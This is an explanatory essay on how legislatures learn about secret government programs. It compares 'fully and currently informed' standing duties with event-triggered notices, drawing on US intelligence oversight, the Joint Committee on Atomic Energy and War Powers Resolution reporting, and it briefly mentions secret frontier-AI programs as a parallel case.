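# Standing duties to inform legislatures compared with event-triggered notices

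## How a legislature learns what a secret program is doing

Legislatures need to know what government programs do to fund them and write laws for them well. They can learn about most programs from many sources, but for secret ones, such as intelligence collection and covert operations, they depend largely on what the executive branch tells them. They therefore pass laws requiring it to inform them, and these laws follow two main designs. A standing duty requires an agency to keep a legislative committee continuously informed about a whole field of activity; the usual American wording is "fully and currently informed". An event-triggered notice requires the agency to report only when something described in the law happens, usually by a deadline. Many programs fall under both. A legislature would face the same choice if its government secretly ran a program to build or operate frontier AI models,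 meaning models at or near the most capable level that exists.

### What secrecy takes away

When a farm program goes wrong, Congress hears about it. Farmers live close together, organize, and send their representatives free information. Zegart's *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight* gives these as reasons why Congress always has plenty of experts on farm subsidies and few on intelligence. Reporters and academics also follow the program, and people it has harmed can sue.

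Secrecy removes most of the outside scrutiny that helps a legislature learn what an agency is doing. Bob Graham, a former chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told Grossman and Simon (2008), in *And Congress Shall Know the Truth*, that intelligence is "a black box", without the journalists, interest groups and academics who watch the rest of the federal government. He compared it with Walter Reed, the army hospital, where reporters from *The Washington Post*, not the Pentagon, exposed the problems. A Cato Institute commentary on the CIA's dealings with congressional inquiries adds that the courts also give intelligence agencies only limited scrutiny.

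Zegart reports that 1,101 of the 25,189 interest groups in a 2008 directory dealt with foreign policy of any kind, and that intelligence attracts only a fraction of that interest. Zegart also reports that two of the 535 members of the 111th Congress (2009–2011) had ever worked in an intelligence agency. Graham estimated that learning the basics took members half of their eight-year terms on his committee.

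Committee staff do not fill the gaps in what legislators know about secret programs. *A Candid Look at the Senate Intelligence Committee* (Federation of American Scientists, 2013) revisits a 1992 article by Mary Sturtevant, who worked for the committee. She wrote that about a dozen full-time budget staff, across four committees in both chambers, reviewed the work of tens of thousands of people. They relied especially on information from the agencies they were supposed to oversee. The budget process drew their attention to new projects, while the great majority of continuing programs went unexamined. Her figures are old, but the dependence she described results from classification, so a larger staff would still have to get its facts from the agencies.

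Asking questions is of limited help to legislators, because a committee cannot ask about a program it has never heard of. Grossman and Simon quote former Senator Mike DeWine's complaint that intelligence officials answer questions, "but you have to ask the right questions." A duty to inform also depends on legislators' willingness to listen, and some have preferred not to hear. When the director of central intelligence tried to give Senator John Stennis a full account of CIA operations in 1973, Stennis stopped him: "Just go ahead and do it, but I don't want to know!" *Governing in the Absence of Angels* (Johnson 2003) reports the exchange and places it at the end of a long period in which reporting to Congress was sketchy and often unwanted.

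### The parts of a notification rule

Any law of this kind has seven parts: a duty holder, a recipient, a subject, a test for reporting, a deadline, required content, and exceptions. Legislators can draft each part tightly or loosely, and the American law on intelligence activities shows how much each part can matter. *Statutory Procedures Under Which Congress Is To Be Informed of U.S. Intelligence* (Cumming, 2006), a Congressional Research Service memorandum, sets out that law's terms.

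The duty holder is the official or body that must inform the legislature. A 1980 act gave this duty to the director of central intelligence and the heads of the agencies. In 1991 Congress gave the president primary responsibility, because the Senate committee thought a president might know of sensitive activities that no single agency head knew about.

The executive informs the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence and the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence about secret programs. In practice, it usually tells each committee's chair and senior minority member first, and the other members afterwards. According to the online magazine War on the Rocks, the executive often decides by itself which group of legislators learns what, and no clear rules guide the decision.

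The general duty covers all "intelligence activities", a term that the statute extends to covert action but otherwise leaves undefined, so on its face it sets no test for which activities to report. The duty also covers any "significant anticipated" activity, which the Senate committee took to mean important new programs and specific activities with major foreign policy implications. This second part contains a significance test, which leaves the duty holder to judge whether a matter is important enough to report.

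Deadlines for informing a legislature can be as loose as "currently". Under US law, the president is supposed to notify the congressional intelligence committees before a covert action starts. If he withholds that notice, he must inform them "in a timely fashion". The executive branch read this phrase as allowing delay for as long as the president thought necessary, while the legislators who negotiated the 1991 act took it to mean a few days.

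Officials must report a significant anticipated activity in writing, with a concise statement of the facts and an explanation of why the activity matters. The exceptions can undo much of the duty to inform. Officials must show "due regard" for protecting sources and methods, and the Senate committee accepted that in extremely rare circumstances they might hold back sensitive details. The president may also limit notice of a covert action finding (the written determination that authorizes a covert action) to the Gang of Eight, which consists of the party leaders of both chambers and the senior members of both intelligence committees.

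Laws that require officials to inform the legislature come in four kinds, depending on what triggers the duty. The table gives an invented one-sentence example of each, addressed to the director of an imaginary secret Office.

| Kind of duty | Invented wording | What sets it off | What the committee can conclude from silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing duty | "The Director shall keep the Committee fully and currently informed of all activities of the Office." | Nothing; it runs all the time | The Director saw nothing worth telling, or chose not to tell it |
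| Event-triggered notice | "The Director shall notify the Committee in writing within 48 hours after any person outside the Office gains access to restricted material." | The event | No such event took place, or the Director missed it, read the words narrowly or broke the law |
| Scheduled report | "On March 1 and September 1 of each year the Director shall report to the Committee on the cost, staffing and progress of every project of the Office." | The calendar | Between due dates, nothing; after one, that the report is late |
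| Duty to answer requests | "The Director shall furnish, within 14 days, any information about the Office that the Committee requests." | A question | Nobody has asked |

A standing duty goes further than a duty to answer requests. The Senate committee wrote in 1980 that it expected the executive to volunteer information, not just supply it on request. It also took "fully and currently informed" to mean complete and timely notice, in whatever detail the committee might require. Cumming traces the phrase to the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Under that act, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy demanded information as well as waiting for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*.

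### Two ways to miss something

A statute that lists the events requiring notice can miss an event in two ways, and in neither case has the Director clearly broken the law. The first is that the Office reads a listed event narrowly. Suppose a contractor's technician copies restricted material from the Office onto a private laptop, and the Office recovers the laptop the same evening. Under the event-triggered notice above, the Director has to decide whether the technician counts as a "person outside the Office". If the Office's lawyers conclude that contractors with security clearances are insiders, no notice goes out. The second is that something happens that the drafters hadn't thought to list, such as the Office discovering that a tool it built has been collecting data on a friendly government for months.

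The standing duty covers both the laptop and the tool, but the Director's judgment can still leave the committee uninformed. She may consider a laptop recovered within hours too minor to mention. She may mention it eight months later, in a briefing on other matters. Or she may report at once that the Office "addressed a personnel security issue", which is true but gives the committee no reason to ask anything further.

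A standing duty to inform can miss important matters even if every director is honest. No agency can report everything, and a dozen staff could not read it all if one did. Someone has to select, and the law leaves the selection to the duty holder, who knows the most and also has the most to lose. So every standing duty contains a significance test in practice, whether or not Congress wrote one. A nervous director can also report too much, hiding an important item among four hundred trivial ones.

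A list of reportable events that includes a significance test has the weaknesses of both. A duty to report "any significant unauthorized access" within 48 hours does not cover events the drafters did not foresee or unauthorized access the Director considers minor.

### Rules and standards

Legal scholars know the choice between event-triggered notices and a standing duty to inform as one between rules and standards. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguished the two by when a law gets its content. Lawmakers settle the content of a rule before anyone acts, while a standard gets its content afterwards, when somebody judges what a person did. A speed limit is a rule, and a requirement to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. Similarly, a list of reportable events consists of rules, while a duty to keep the legislature "fully and currently informed" is a standard.

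The economic case for a rule or a standard depends on how often someone must work out what the law demands. The drafters of a rule do this once. Under a standard, officials do it for each case, as does anyone who later judges them. A list of reportable events is therefore worth drafting when the same kind of event will recur and the drafters can describe it in advance. A standard works better for rare or novel events, where drafting a list would be wasted effort or impossible. Kaplow also argued that behavior follows a law's content more closely when people can easily find out what it requires, as they usually can with a rule. A duty officer at night can check an incident against a list, but will probably leave the meaning of "fully" for someone senior to consider later.

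On this account, a legislature should list the failures it already knows about and keep a standing duty for everything else. Kaplow insisted that the level of detail is a separate matter. A list whose only entry is "any serious incident" works like a standard, although it looks like a rule, and pages of agreed examples can make a standing duty work more like a rule.

A standard such as "fully and currently informed" depends on someone deciding later what it requires. In ordinary law, courts do this case by case until people have a fair idea of what a word like "reasonable" means. This works poorly for a secret program because few disputes over one reach a court. The legislative committee could take the court's place, but it can judge an omission only after learning of it. Until then, the official who must inform the committee decides what the standard means, with no past cases to check her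 interpretation against.

### Patrols and alarms

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) describes two ways for Congress to watch the executive. In police-patrol oversight, Congress examines a sample of what agencies do, on its own initiative, to find and discourage violations. In fire-alarm oversight, it sets up procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine agencies' decisions, complain about them and seek a remedy. Patrols take time and mostly find nothing, so legislators favor alarms, and Congress may still have control over an agency when it holds no hearings. Johnson reports that in later data collected by Joel Aberbach, patrols had overtaken alarms, though only in domestic policy.

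Standing duties and event-triggered notices correspond poorly to the patrols and alarms of the 1984 theory, because in that theory outsiders sound the alarm, whereas under both kinds of duty the agency reports on itself. The theory does predict how legislators will use each one. A notice suits members with little time because they receive it without having to ask, and it concerns a definite event that demands attention. A standing duty produces a stream of briefings whose value depends on follow-up questions, which are a form of patrol. Grossman and Simon argue that the intelligence committees have little incentive to do this work, since members operate behind closed doors and can seldom claim credit for what they prevent. How much information a standing duty produces will therefore probably depend heavily on how hard the committee's chair works.

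The larger difficulty is that few people are in a position to raise an alarm. Grossman and Simon apply the theory to intelligence and conclude that Congress has few outsiders to rely on. That leaves leaks to the press and tips from inside the agencies, and people who provide either risk their careers. Ordinary regulation also has a check on false alarms. Bawn (1994), in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, notes that people who complain have a stake in the outcome and are not necessarily credible, but that Congress hears from both the winners and the losers, generally knows what each side wants, and can discount their claims accordingly. A secret program seldom has two such sides, and a committee that receives a single anonymous tip has little to compare it with.

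Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, widened the idea of an alarm to include an agency's own reports, so their model is more useful here. An informant who knows the facts tells the legislature whether a proposed policy is better or worse for it than the existing one. The informant may lie, but an independent verifier then reveals the truth with probability *v*, and an exposed liar incurs a penalty *t*. The expected penalty for lying is therefore *t* × *v*. Policies are points on a line from 0 to 1, and each player's loss is the distance between the outcome and its own favorite point. The informant can gain at most the distance between the two policies by lying, so it never benefits from lying when that distance is smaller than *t* × *v*. If *t* is 0.4 and *v* is 0.5, the legislature can rule out lies about any change smaller than 0.2. If secrecy cuts *v*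 to 0.05, that threshold falls to 0.02. As the expected penalty rises, it deters lies about small changes first and lies about large changes, where the informant has the most to gain, last.

Three other things can help the legislature learn: a chance of verification even without a penalty, an informant who wants what the legislature wants, and costly actions that the legislature can observe. In the model, learning from reports is impossible only when all four conditions are missing. Secrecy weakens most of them. For example, a committee can see a large request for new money, which is a costly action, but a continuing program can quietly change its purpose without making such a request.

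The informant in the model has to say something, but the head of a secret program can stay silent, so the wording of the duty to inform matters. If the law requires notice of a specific event, silence amounts to a statement that the event did not happen. If it later emerges that the event did happen, the breach is clear and the official can be penalized. Silence about an event the law does not list carries no penalty. Under a standing duty, every omission carries some penalty, but usually a small one, because the official can say the matter seemed minor at the time.

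Neither wording does much to raise *v*, the chance that the truth comes out. To raise it, Lupia and McCubbins point to verifiers that Congress creates, such as its audit office, now the Government Accountability Office. A verifier needs access to a secret program, and even the congressional committees often have to negotiate for access with the agencies they oversee, according to War on the Rocks.

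## The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1946–1977

The first American standing duty of this kind covered the atomic bomb. From 1946, Congress required the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that ran the nuclear program, to keep a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy "fully and currently informed". The wording hardly changed over the next three decades, but the committee's influence over the program changed a great deal. The committee was passive until 1949 and forceful afterwards. It fought the Commission's chairman in the mid-1950s, and by 1960 it dominated the agency. Most of this change must have had causes other than the wording.

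### The wording of 1946 and 1954

Congress had no regular way to follow the Manhattan Project, the wartime army program that built the bomb. Officials hid the project's funding requests in the budgets of several agencies, and the chairmen of the Appropriations and Military Affairs committees in both chambers reviewed them. These four men acted as an informal joint committee and kept its secrets. Harold Green and Allen Rosenthal, whose 1961 study of the joint committee the Congressional Research Service draws on, thought this arrangement might have been the model for the drafters of the 1946 law.

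After the war, the War Department proposed a commission that would have kept atomic energy close to the military. Senator Brien McMahon of Connecticut responded with a bill that proposed civilian control and a joint committee. He argued that Congress needed "the means of watching over" the new agency so that lawmakers could change the law as circumstances changed. Neither chamber debated the committee at length. Members argued mostly about patents and private industry, although Representative Clare Boothe Luce described many of them as torn between distaste for the Commission's "vast dictatorial domestic powers" and fear for national security without it.

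*An Act for the development and control of atomic energy*, usually called the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, required the new Atomic Energy Commission to keep a joint committee of Congress informed of its work. Section 15(b) says the Commission "shall keep the joint committee fully and currently informed with respect to the ...". That sentence contains no significance test, fixed deadline or exception for sensitive matters. The committee, with nine members from each chamber, could issue subpoenas, hire its own experts, and use the staff and information of any department. The Commission also had to send a report to the whole Congress every January and July.

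The 1946 duty had one large gap, since it did not require the armed forces to inform the Joint Committee. They had to keep the Commission informed of their atomic work through a liaison committee of officers, but the Commission had to inform Congress only about its own activities.

Section 202 of the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* closed that gap. Later accounts sometimes misplace the section in the 1946 act. The Commission now had a standing duty to keep the committee "fully and currently informed" about "all of the Commission's activities". The Defense Department had the same duty for everything "relating to the development, utilization, or application of atomic energy". Every other agency had to supply any information the committee requested about its atomic work. The committee had to hold hearings on the state of the atomic industry in the first sixty days of each session, and it also received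 a scheduled report twice a year.

Putting the duty in a statute mattered. Herbert Jasper, who reviewed the committee's record for the Congressional Research Service in 1975, thought the Commission might have ignored the same words in a congressional resolution. Still, officials who kept silent were unlikely to be prosecuted. The 1954 act made willful violations a crime, but it left every prosecution to the attorney general, who served the same president as the officials he would have had to charge.

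### What arrived late in the 1940s

Green and Rosenthal called 1947 to 1949 a period of relative passivity. During those years the committee missed or learned late several things it would have wanted to know.

The Joint Committee began work without knowing about the commitments to Britain that President Franklin Roosevelt had made in secret wartime agreements on atomic matters. *Atomic Shield*, Hewlett and Duncan's official history of the Commission in these years, records that Senator Arthur Vandenberg was unaware of the relationship in early 1947, although he sat on the committee and had been the first to propose creating such a body. David Lilienthal, the Commission's first chairman, asked the State Department to inform Congress, and the committee learned of the agreements later that year. The duty to report fell on the wrong body, because the law imposed it only on the Commission while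 diplomats held the secret.

The size of the bomb stockpile is a harder case, because the Commission had custody of the weapons. In the spring of 1947, Lilienthal and the secretary of war approved the stockpile figures, and Lilienthal briefed President Harry Truman. By mid-1948 the country had fifty implosion bombs, according to *Brotherhood of the Bomb*'s *Notes for Chapter Eleven*. The first delivery of stockpile data to the committee that Hewlett and Duncan list was in the second half of 1951, after the members had voted on the matter. The committee as a body therefore apparently did not know in the late 1940s how many bombs the country had, though a chairman may have learned the number privately.

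The number of weapons in the Commission's own vaults clearly fell within "the Commission's activities", so the statute already covered it. The vote suggests that the members themselves had been deciding whether to be told the number, much as Senator Stennis later chose not to hear about CIA operations. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the Commission's scientific advisers, told the committee in April 1949 that he regretted the lack of any chance for public debate on the size of the stockpile. Later that year a majority of the committee defended the Commission's record, partly by arguing that the stockpile was growing. If the members still lacked the number, they had to take the Commission's word for how fast it was growing.

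The best-documented delay concerned missing uranium. On February 7, 1949, employees at Argonne, a Commission laboratory near Chicago, found that a bottle holding about 289 grams of uranium had disappeared from a storage vault. According to Hewlett and Duncan, the Commission's security officer at the laboratory learned of the loss a week later. The Chicago office believed that someone had misplaced the bottle or emptied it into a can of recovered metal. It assigned a technician to search, but the work was slow because only careful laboratory analysis could show whether the uranium had gone into the can. The office told Washington on March 21 and called in the FBI a week later. The commissioners received formal notice on April 13. On April 27, 79 days after the discovery, the Commission told McMahon, who by then chaired the committee.

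Forty-two of those 79 days passed before the news left Chicago, 23 more before the commissioners formally heard it, and 14 more before McMahon did. So for more than half of the delay, nobody at headquarters could have told Congress. A duty to inform "currently" does little if the agency's staff do not report upwards, and the 1946 act did not specify whose knowledge triggered the duty.

Three weeks after McMahon heard about the missing uranium, the *New York Daily News* published the story under the headline "Atom Bomb Uranium Vanishes". That afternoon officials told the committee in closed session that they had recovered most of it, that the bottle and just over four grams were still missing, and that nobody had stolen anything. McMahon concluded that no harm had come of it. Senator William Knowland asked how the Commission could be sure where any of its material was, and Representative Sterling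 Cole called the delay inexcusable. Lilienthal admitted to a Senate appropriations subcommittee that the Commission had moved too slowly.

An event-triggered notice might have worked better. If the law had required notice within 48 hours of a laboratory discovering any loss of nuclear material, the Commission would have been in breach by February 9. But such a rule would have given the Chicago office a reason to keep calling the bottle misplaced rather than lost.

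That spring, the Commission was also embarrassed by a large cost overrun at Hanford, its plutonium plant in Washington State. Neither design would have helped, because the Commission could not report the overrun before discovering it. Even the committee members who defended the Commission agreed that the discovery had taken far too long.

The uranium story helped set off a summer of hearings on what Senator Bourke Hickenlooper, the committee's previous chairman, called "incredible mismanagement". The hearings showed that the standing duty had given the committee plenty of material before 1949, though the committee had done little with it. Lilienthal defended himself by pointing to his many reports to the committee. The majority cleared the Commission in an 87-page report. Hickenlooper's three-page minority report condemned it, drawing on secret information and testimony that the committee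 had collected since its creation. Committee members seem to have worried more about leaks than about omissions. That spring Lilienthal had to answer the charge that the Commission's latest twice-yearly report revealed too much, and he went through its photographs one by one to show that they had already appeared in print.

### Why the committee grew stronger

Green and Rosenthal dated the change to late 1949, when the committee began to urge a "willing but cautious" Commission to expand its programs. In September 1949, American aircraft over the Pacific picked up radioactive debris from the first Soviet atomic test. While Truman was still deciding whether to build a hydrogen bomb, members of the committee visited the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, held hearings and pressed for the new weapon. McMahon had recently returned as chairman, and William Borden, a former bomber pilot, had joined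 the staff in January 1949, according to *Brotherhood of the Bomb*. No amendment to the duty to inform explains the timing of the change. The Congressional Research Service concludes that personalities and circumstances, more than the original design, made the committee powerful.

The joint committee's staff was part of its strength from the start. In 1946 Congress limited most standing committees to four professional and six clerical employees, but the joint committee had no such limit and averaged about twenty. The committee's own account of its work (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1974) lists a consultant from Congress's audit office among its staff. The committee therefore had something close to the independent verifier that Lupia and McCubbins recommend.

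The committee also received every bill that mainly concerned atomic energy, and apart from the Appropriations committees no other committee had much say on the subject. Members could join without giving up another assignment, and few left. Chet Holifield and Melvin Price, both original members, were still serving in 1974. Bob Graham's complaint about how long intelligence committee members took to learn the basics would hardly have applied to them.

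The committee's staff and jurisdiction gave it the capacity to act, but it was passive in 1947 despite having both, because the Commission did not regularly need anything from it. Under the 1946 act the Commission had permanent authority to operate, so it could go for years without asking the committee for legislation. Around 1950 the committee sought a say over the Commission's spending plans, but Lilienthal opposed it. In 1954 Congress began to require its approval for new construction and land purchases. It widened the requirement in 1957 and extended it to the Commission's whole budget in 1963. After that, the Commission had to explain all its programs every year to legislators who could refuse to authorize them.

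Confirmation hearings gave the committee's senators another chance to make requests. In 1950 the committee voted against a new term for Sumner Pike, a commissioner who had argued against the hydrogen bomb, but Pike kept his seat. The hearings gave the senators much more leverage later in the decade.

The committee probably learned the most by insisting on hearing about matters while they were still undecided. An agency can satisfy a broad reading of "currently" by reporting only finished decisions, but legislators can then only complain. The joint committee expected to take part in decisions, and Representative Craig Hosmer, one of its members, said in 1960 that he sometimes saw only a "shadowy and blurred understanding" of which ones belonged to the committee and which to the Commission.

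### The dispute with Lewis Strauss

The worst conflict over information came just after Congress had made the duty its broadest. Lewis Strauss, who became chairman of the Commission in 1953, also advised President Dwight Eisenhower on atomic energy. After the Democrats took control of Congress in 1955, Strauss insisted on withholding what the Congressional Research Service describes only as "certain information" from the committee. He argued that disclosure would interfere with his ability to give the president confidential advice.

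That argument exploited a weakness in the wording. Section 202 covered the Commission's activities but did not specify whether the duty applied when the chairman discussed them with the president in a different role. A man with both jobs could call such a conversation private counsel and claim that he had no duty to tell the committee about it. The 1954 act had no exception on its face for presidential advice, but Strauss in effect added one.

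Senator Clinton Anderson of New Mexico led the opposition to Strauss. The two men had already quarreled over electricity supplies for the Commission's plants and over Strauss's refusal to support Oppenheimer against charges of disloyalty, so access to information was only one cause of their conflict. But Anderson believed that Congress had to take part in the work of executive agencies, and he reacted angrily to every attempt to withhold information.

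The two sides settled the dispute through appointments, without a ruling on what the duty meant. In 1958 Strauss declined another term. The committee agreed to confirm his successor, John McCone, only after he assured it, in public and closed hearings, that he shared its view of how to run the Commission. McCone then worked closely with the committee, at times against the president's budget policy. Green and Rosenthal described the years from 1958 to 1960 as calm, with the committee's leadership secure.

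In Lupia and McCubbins's terms, the committee had found a way to penalize silence without relying on prosecutors. The penalty fell on the next nominee instead of the person who had withheld the information, and the committee could impose it only if it knew that somebody was withholding something. The agency's structure probably helped the committee find out, because five commissioners ran the agency and they often disagreed. Strauss himself, as an ordinary commissioner in the 1940s, had opposed the export of radioactive isotopes, and the committee knew of his dissent. The committee would have believed a single director with no colleagues of equal rank more readily, and would have had more trouble checking what he said.

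The calm also depended on the committee staying united. In 1973 a new Commission chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, reorganized the agency's staff without the committee's consent. Some members objected, others admired her for it, and the reorganization stood. Jasper observed that a united committee almost always got its way, but a Commission chairman with enough support inside the agency could win when the committee split.

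### Adding waiting periods

Besides the standing duty, Congress used unusually strong event-triggered notices. Before taking certain actions, the Commission had to submit them to Congress or the committee and wait. The 1946 act contained one such rule, and Congress added more from 1951. The table gives the main examples, most of them from the Joint Committee's own account. In most cases, only days when Congress was in session counted toward the waiting period.

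| Proposed action | In the law | Waiting period |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing a new civilian use of atomic energy | From 1946 | 90 days |
| Sharing secret atomic data with another country | From 1951 | 30 days |
| Agreeing to military cooperation with an ally | From 1958 | 60 days |
| Setting criteria for enriching nuclear material for outside customers | From 1964 | 45 days |
| Agreeing to civilian cooperation with another country | By 1974 | 30 days |
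| Classing a new substance as nuclear material | By 1974 | 30 days |
| Guaranteeing a purchase price for privately made plutonium | By 1974 | 45 days |

Congress never relied on the standing duty alone. Under section 7(b) of the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the Commission had to report to the president whenever it thought a civilian use of atomic energy had become practical. The president then had to send the report to Congress, and the Commission could not issue a license until 90 days had passed. This early trigger contained a significance test, because the words "in its opinion" let the Commission decide when a use had become practical.

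Green and Rosenthal thought the waiting periods were obviously meant to give the committee a chance to block an action before it happened. A standing duty to keep the committee fully and currently informed could not ensure this, because the Commission could meet it by telling the committee on a Monday that it would send secret data abroad on the Tuesday. A waiting period fixed how much time the committee had to respond. Congress could also block a proposed defense agreement by passing a concurrent resolution, which needs both chambers but not the president's signature. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress could not veto executive actions in this way, but a requirement to report and wait does not need such a veto.

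A waiting period was also self-enforcing, because an agreement for cooperation could not take legal effect until the executive had submitted it and the period had ended. Officials who wanted an agreement therefore had good reason to report it promptly, whatever they thought of the committee. Under a standing duty, by contrast, the committee had to discover an omission before it could object.

Several of the waiting periods came with new powers, however, so they do not necessarily show that the standing duty had failed. The 1946 act had barred any exchange of information with other countries on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. When Congress loosened the restrictions on sharing data in 1951, it added the 30-day wait. It added similar waits in 1958, when it allowed wider military exchanges with allies, and in 1964, when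 it let the Commission enrich material for private and foreign customers. A general duty to inform was enough while the law forbade an action outright, but once the executive could decide, the committee wanted to see each case first.

Every item in the table is a planned, formal act with a document that somebody could submit. The committee's 1974 list includes no trigger for a loss, an accident or a leak. Twenty-five years after Argonne, the committee still depended on the standing duty for news of missing uranium.

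The committee usually held a prompt hearing on each proposal, but many times it waived the waiting period to speed matters up. It seldom needed its veto, because the Commission consulted it early and so rarely sent it a proposal it would reject.

### What other members did not know

The standing duty was owed to eighteen members of Congress, and the other five hundred or so gained little from it directly. By 1971, for example, Senator Stuart Symington had served on the Armed Services Committee for many years and was also a senior member of the Foreign Relations Committee. When his Foreign Relations subcommittee asked where the United States kept atomic weapons overseas, the military refused to say. Symington then obtained a seat on the joint committee. According to a 1973 newspaper report that the Congressional Research Service quotes, he learned only then how many atomic weapons the military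 had, where they were, and how the Pentagon bought them.

The Defense Department gave the joint committee the same facts it refused to give Symington's subcommittee. Since 1954 the law had required the department to keep the joint committee informed, but the department had no comparable duty to the subcommittee. Symington's case is good evidence that the wording of a duty matters, though it cannot explain why the joint committee fared better at some times than at others.

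The joint committee also shows how a duty to inform one committee can keep information from the rest of the legislature. It guarded its secrets closely, and from 1954 it could classify information that originated within it. By law, its members had to report to their own chambers only "from time to time", with recommendations. Other legislators relied largely on committee members' advice when voting on nuclear weapons and reactors, and could not see the evidence behind it.

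### A committee that wanted the program to grow

The most serious charge against the joint committee was that it used its extensive knowledge to promote the program it oversaw. Green and Rosenthal saw its "positive sense of mission" as its essence. In 1974 the committee itself listed projects it had "expedited and supported", including nuclear ships, the hydrogen bomb, atomic power stations, a breeder reactor and food irradiation. When Symington joined, he was shocked by how closely the committee worked with the Commission and the Pentagon. He objected especially to the influence of Vice Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the navy's nuclear propulsion program. In 1976 Common Cause, an advocacy group, called the committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry".

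Common Cause was a campaigning group, and the committee did have real disputes with the Commission, but these were mostly about speed and control. Hickenlooper's minority complained in 1949 that the Commission should have made more progress on weapons. In 1955 the committee wanted faster development of civilian power. Its members had stronger reasons to ask about delays and hesitation than about reactor safety or radioactive waste.

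The committee's closeness to the Commission probably improved the flow of information, as Lupia and McCubbins's model would predict when both sides want the same thing. The Commission's staff could be frank with a committee that would defend their budget, as it did against the House Appropriations Committee in the early years. The committee's part in matters that were still undecided had a similar effect, but members who had helped to choose a project would have had to expose their own mistakes to expose the Commission's.

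The standing duty probably did not cause this by itself. Members had chosen to join, most already favored nuclear power, and the committee's near-monopoly kept out rivals who might have asked different questions. A second committee with the same right to information but no stake in expansion might have used that information better. The critics' case is strongest on this point, because secrecy and exclusive jurisdiction together left few others in Congress who could check what the committee was told or what it had failed to ask.

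By the early 1970s some of the committee's members had begun to worry about safety, and outside groups objected that the Commission both promoted and regulated atomic energy. In 1974 Congress split the Commission into a regulator and a research agency, and the House gave another committee some of the oversight of civilian nuclear power. Congress abolished the joint committee in August 1977. The Energy Secretary still has a version of the duty to inform Congress, and Congress later wrote a similar one for nuclear negotiations with other countries.

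## Forty-eight-hour notices of military and cyber operations

The Joint Committee's waiting periods applied to planned acts that officials could submit in advance. Military operations often start too fast for that, so the War Powers Resolution, which Congress passed over President Richard Nixon's veto on November 7, 1973, relied mainly on notice just after the event. Congress had reason to want at least that much, because the executive had bombed Cambodia during the Vietnam War and hidden the campaign from it (Bridgeman, 2020, *War Powers Resolution Reporting*). Later laws added similar notices for raids and cyber operations. These requirements are the clearest American examples of event-triggered notice.

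### Three triggers and one clock

Section 4(a) of the Resolution applies when Congress has not declared war. The president must report in writing within 48 hours of sending American forces:

- into hostilities, or into a situation where "imminent involvement in hostilities is clearly indicated by the circumstances";
- into a foreign country's territory, airspace or waters "while equipped for combat", unless the deployment is only for supply, replacement, repair or training; or
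- into a foreign country in numbers that "substantially enlarge" a combat-equipped American force already there.

Each report must give the circumstances that made the deployment necessary, the president's legal authority for it, and its estimated scope and duration. If the operation continues, the president must also send Congress a scheduled report at least every six months.

Of the events that require notice, only hostilities put a time limit on the operation. The Congressional Research Service's *Understanding the War Powers Resolution* (2025) explains that the president must then stop using the forces after 60 days unless Congress has authorized the operation, has extended the period by law, or cannot meet because of an armed attack on the country. He can add 30 days if he certifies that the troops need the time to withdraw safely.

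The 60-day period starts when the president files the report or when it was due, whichever comes first, so he cannot legally delay it by not filing. But someone has to establish that a report was due. Congress has done so once, in a 1983 law declaring that the hostilities trigger had applied to American forces in Lebanon since August 29, 1983. Courts have declined to settle such disputes in recent decades.

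The House committee that drafted the bill explained in its report, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *The War Powers Resolution*, that it chose "hostilities" over "armed conflict" because the term was somewhat broader. It covered a confrontation in which nobody had yet fired but there was a "clear and present danger of armed conflict". The committee also gave examples to clarify "substantially enlarge". Doubling an embassy's guard from five Marines to ten would not require a report, nor would sending 1,000 more men to join 300,000 in Europe, but sending 1,000 to join 4,000 at Guantanamo Bay would. The statute includes none of this guidance and leaves "hostilities" undefined.

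### What presidents have filed

The latest Congressional Research Service compilation, updated in March 2019, lists 168 reports from 1975 through March 2017. Only one cited the hostilities trigger. President Gerald Ford filed it in May 1975, after American forces recovered the *Mayaguez*, a ship that Cambodia had seized. The fighting was over by the time he reported it, so the 60-day limit no longer mattered.

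Bridgeman's database includes only the initial 48-hour reports and has 105 through the end of 2019. The larger official total probably includes the six-monthly reports too. Nixon filed no 48-hour reports, Jimmy Carter filed one, and Barack Obama filed 22 in his second term alone. By July 24, 2025, the database had more than 120, according to *Methodology*, its guide to how researchers classified the reports. Presidents have filed more since then, including one on a strike in the Caribbean in September 2025 and two on Iran in 2026.

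Presidents almost never name a trigger, so Bridgeman's researchers inferred it from each report's text. Even under the executive branch's own narrow reading of "hostilities", they classed 38 of the 105 reports as hostilities reports. They found 56 that described combat-equipped deployments and 21 that described enlargements, with some reports in more than one category. In 37 of the 38 hostilities reports, the president described something that met the executive branch's definition of hostilities but did not cite the provision that starts the clock.

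The reports explain what happened well but give little useful information about what will happen next. All but two of the 105 named a legal authority, and 97 relied on the president's constitutional powers alone. Almost all described the mission intelligibly. But 68 said in some form that the operation would end when the mission was complete. Only 29 gave a specific duration, and in 24 of those the operation had lasted less than 48 hours. Officials may not know how long a two-day-old operation will last, although Bridgeman points out that the Defense Department generally plans for these contingencies.

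The next report to Congress is due six months after the first, which is four months after a 60-day clock would have run out. In the meantime, the Resolution obliges the president to answer legislators' questions, but no one has to tell them whether the fighting has stopped unless they ask.

### Libya and the meaning of "hostilities"

In March 2011 the United States and its allies began bombing Libyan government forces. The Congressional Research Service's *War Powers Resolution* records that President Obama submitted a report to Congress on March 21, so Congress was notified promptly. Congress never authorized the campaign, but American aircraft kept flying after the law's 60-day limit, counted from the report, ended on May 20.

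Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, defended this before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. He argued that the campaign did not amount to the "hostilities" that trigger the 60-day limit, because its mission, the exposure of American forces, the risk of escalation, and the military means used were all limited. No American ground troops were fighting, and Libyan forces had little ability to hit the aircraft above them. Unlike some earlier administrations, Koh did not claim that the 60-day limit was unconstitutional.

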